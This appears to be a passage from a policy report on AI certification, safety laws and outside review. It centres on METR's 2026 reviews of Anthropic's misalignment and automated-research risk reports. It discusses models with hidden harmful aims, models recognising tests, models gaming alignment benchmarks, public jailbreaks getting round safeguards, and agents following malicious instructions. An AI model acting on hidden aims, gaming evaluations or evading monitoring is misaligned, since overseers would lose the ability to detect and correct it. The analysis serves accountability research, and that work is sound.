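| Accredited certification | A certification body under the supervision of an accreditation body | That the organisation or product met a named standard at the time of the audit | The certificate may not cover the product |
| Government testing | A public institute | Whatever the institute publishes | Many results stay private |
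| Court case | A judge or jury, with expert witnesses | Whether the developer took reasonable care | It comes after the harm |

Self-declaration has some value, because a false claim can count as deceiving customers. The EU's AI Act relies on it heavily. Providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, and outside bodies have a role mainly in some biometric systems and in products that already need an outside check.

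Accreditation adds a second layer of checking, in which a national accreditation body audits the certification body that audits the developer. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what auditors of AI management systems need to know and do. Accreditation reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the developer still pays for its own audit.

In a negligence case, a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but it doesn't have to accept common industry practice as careful enough. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug owners fitted radios at the time. A developer that never practises stopping its agents could lose a case in the same way, even if its competitors don't practise either.

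Legislatures can also write guidance into a legal defence. A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through red teaming, or through an internal review if the company also substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one.

### Certifying an organisation and testing a product

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organisation's management system (the policies, roles, records and reviews through which it controls its AI work). An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. One control requires it to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and the criteria it will use. An auditor can check that these criteria exist and that staff applied them, but the organisation chooses the criteria.

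Two companies that sell AI agents that handle refunds could hold the same certificate even if attackers succeed in 2% of scenarios against one agent and 60% against the other. This can happen if each company followed its own rules for running attacks before each release, recording the results and meeting to discuss them.

Auditors also work from samples. If a company has 200 release files and skipped the red-team exercise for ten of them, an auditor who opens ten files at random has a 59% chance of finding none of the omissions.

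Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026, a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The auditors may have done everything the standard requires. They sample procedures and don't attack the product, so a company can hold a management certificate while an important safeguard has an eleven-month gap.

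The European standard EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October 2026. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that the Act requires a documented quality management system but gives no detailed standard for one, a gap that EN 18286 fills. EN 18286 is also tied more closely to the law than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves organisations to set many of their own objectives.

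The British standards body BSI says in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard, so a buyer should look for the citation. It also extends only to the requirements the standard covers, which concern quality management, so a provider that meets the standard still has to show separately that its product resists attack.

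BSI's training material on AI in regulated products lists three parts of a conformity assessment: assessing and monitoring the quality management system, reviewing the technical documents, and verifying the models and datasets (BSI, 2026). EN 18286 addresses the first part, and attacking the refund agent would belong to the third.

Companies have a practical reason to prefer management certificates, which typically last three years, with a yearly check, and remain valid when the company replaces its model. A product test applies to only one version, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. A useful compromise would be to certify the organisation and require it to publish a short attack test for every release, using a protocol it did not write.

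### What gives guidance legal weight

Several laws now refer to standards or to practices that standards describe. Their dates and penalties differ widely.

| Instrument | Date | What it asks for | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models, with the code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Adversarial testing of the most powerful models; the code gives one way to show compliance | For breach of the duties, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
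| EU rules on high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Robustness, human oversight and quality management | Fines once the rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow | Up to $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Risk management for very large models and "high-impact" uses | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
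| ETSI EN 304 223 | January 2026 | Security testing before release | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to it |

The European code goes further on outside testing than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they look for evaluators and find none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to start looking early. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's duties still apply to both companies.

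The delay to the high-risk rules gave standards writers more time. It also means a recruitment system sold in Europe in early 2027 will not yet have to meet the Act's robustness requirement.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. They can therefore adopt a weak standard or none, provided they describe the choice, but departing from a framework once it is public breaks the law. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

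A law that enforces a company's own promises can encourage the company to promise less. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. He argued that the framework was weaker and placed no binding limits on the company's internal use of models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53. Both could be right, since a company can favour strict rules for everyone while avoiding commitments that bind only itself.

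The Korean fine is too small to worry a large developer. Government purchasing may matter more. The law directs companies to try to have high-impact systems verified or certified before offering them, and directs government bodies to give priority to verified or certified products. A supplier that wants public contracts therefore has a reason to seek certification.

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, requires developers to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment. But it only recommends using independent testers, and it sets no minimum number of hours or pass mark. The developer of the refund agent could therefore meet the requirement with a short internal test. A contract that cites the standard should add a minimum number of hours and a pass mark. EN 304 223 is also separate from the cybersecurity standard that JTC 21 is writing to support the AI Act, though the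 two are easy to confuse.

### What American government testing leaves unpublished

The US government tests models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024 the body now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can measure dangerous abilities directly.

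The announcements leave out most of what an assessor would need, including the full agreements, a list of the models tested, the time allowed for each test and which results would delay a release. The testers advise the developer, who decides whether to release the model.

In an early exception, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The public learned from it that, in most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got round the built-in safeguards the American testers tried. The testers had examined the model before its release, but the institutes published the result four weeks after Anthropic put it on sale.

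The centre has been more open about foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Buyers can use such a comparison, and the centre could publish the same kind of figure for each American model it tests.

There is good reason to keep a result secret when it explains how to make a weapon, but that reason doesn't apply to the hours spent, the version tested or the number of faults still open at release. A standard could require a one-page public notice with those facts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves on safety.

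### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most instructive outside check of 2026 came from METR, the non-profit that had also tested Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. On 20 October, METR published an assessment of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

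Anthropic built its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. A catastrophe would require a model with harmful aims, the ability to act on them, and a failure of safeguards, so the conclusion can hold even if one part of the case is weak.

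The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed with the report's conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to align the models. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

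A model's limited ability is a sound reason to call its risk low today, but that reason stops holding as models improve. In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe without anyone stopping it, so the overall risk is 0.1%. If the second figure rises to 30% for the next model, the overall risk rises to 3%, even though the evidence about its aims is unchanged.

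That evidence is hard to assess, as Anthropic's case against severe hidden misalignment shows. Anthropic says that its experience of earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". It says that its experiments with deliberately bad training and its analysis of how it trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

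That works only if the four pieces of evidence are reasonably independent. Suppose each piece is three times as likely to come from a well-aligned model as from a misaligned one. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If all four share one weakness and together count as only one piece, the chance is still 25%. As with the two valves, a shared cause removes most of the benefit. Test recognition could be such a cause, since it could distort both the tests on current models and the company's experience with earlier ones. It was already the main point of disagreement in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

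Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. The timing was less satisfactory, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared, 97 days after the cut-off date.

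METR had already reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outside reader could not catch that error from the published summary without access to the survey.

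### Access, redaction and independence

In November METR published two more documents on Anthropic. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides whether its models have reached it, and no arbitrator exists to settle such a disagreement.

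The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was based on much wider access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI development, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. This matters for the October review because, when progress is faster, limited ability can't justify a low rating for as long.

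An earlier METR pilot, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four exercises differ in how much the reviewers saw and how much they could publish.

| METR's work in 2026 | What reviewers saw | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Information from all four | Nothing else important, except where the report notes it |
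| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report | No redactions to the review |
| Automated research review, November | The private report and extensive other data | Redactions, with the important ones described |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, and staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Of the exercises at Anthropic, the one that used the most internal data also had the most evidence redacted before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would damage the company commercially and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious because it concerns the same risk that METR was investigating, but relying on it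 lets the company decide which evidence against it is too dangerous to publish. A standard could give that decision to a third party, such as a government institute that reads the full version and certifies that each cut was necessary.

Other critics object to the reviewer. In September, Amodei promised "employee-like" access for embedded evaluators such as METR and compared them with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic, has only about 35 employees, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as a financial benefit. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

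METR's reviews have repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the charge that METR simply protects its host. The point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, and the six METR staff that Mother Jones reports for the new arrangement can watch only a small part of a company with thousands of employees. Bank supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties. Giving AI auditors the legal power to demand documents would make them much more like the supervisors in Amodei's comparison.

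### How far guidance should run ahead of the science

Many of the methods an auditor would check are still unproven. People who work on standards disagree about what the standards should say in the meantime.

Supporters of detailed requirements can point to ISO/IEC 42001, because when a standard leaves the criteria to the developer, two very different products can earn the same certificate. Detailed requirements also produce comparable data, which standards writers need for the next edition. Critics usually reply that details go out of date. That is a good objection to naming a method such as sparse autoencoders, but a much weaker one to rules about records, because an instruction to keep every transcript will probably still make sense in five years.

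Others share ISO/IEC's preference for outcome rules, which leave developers free to find better defences. These rules work well where success is easy to measure, as when the shop counts the money its agent wrongly paid. Nobody can measure hidden aims in the same way. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. An outcome rule based on those benchmarks could make the problem worse by rewarding such training.

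The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), an American trade body, wants guidance to label unproven practices as "aspirational". The best argument for this is that if a voluntary guide lists a practice without comment, a lawyer can later tell a court that every careful company follows it, even if it has never been shown to work. Small developers would then spend money on the practice for legal protection instead of on safety.

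An "aspirational" label could become permanent. A company could cite it for years as a reason to do nothing, while nobody collected the evidence needed to remove it. Publishing guidance as a technical specification already marks it as immature, but the mark applies to the whole document. Labelling individual clauses would be more precise, but each label would need an expiry date and a test for making the clause a requirement. For example, a clause on deception probes could be aspirational until the end of 2028, then become a requirement if two independent trials had confirmed a stated catch rate and false-alarm rate.

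Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the debate starts too late in the process. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so the immediate need is more evidence. Publishing it would let competitors copy methods that work, bring in scientists with no stake in moving faster, and allow outsiders to judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She concludes that shared standards should follow from that evidence.

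The November redactions show the difficulty with a voluntary system, which produces only the evidence that companies agree to release. This is a reason to begin with rules about evidence, which standards bodies can write before the science is settled. A standard can require a developer to state each safety claim precisely, list the tests behind it, give an outside reviewer the full results and say what it withheld from the public. METR could have assessed Anthropic's monitoring more confidently in October with that material, even though nobody yet knows how good monitoring has to be.
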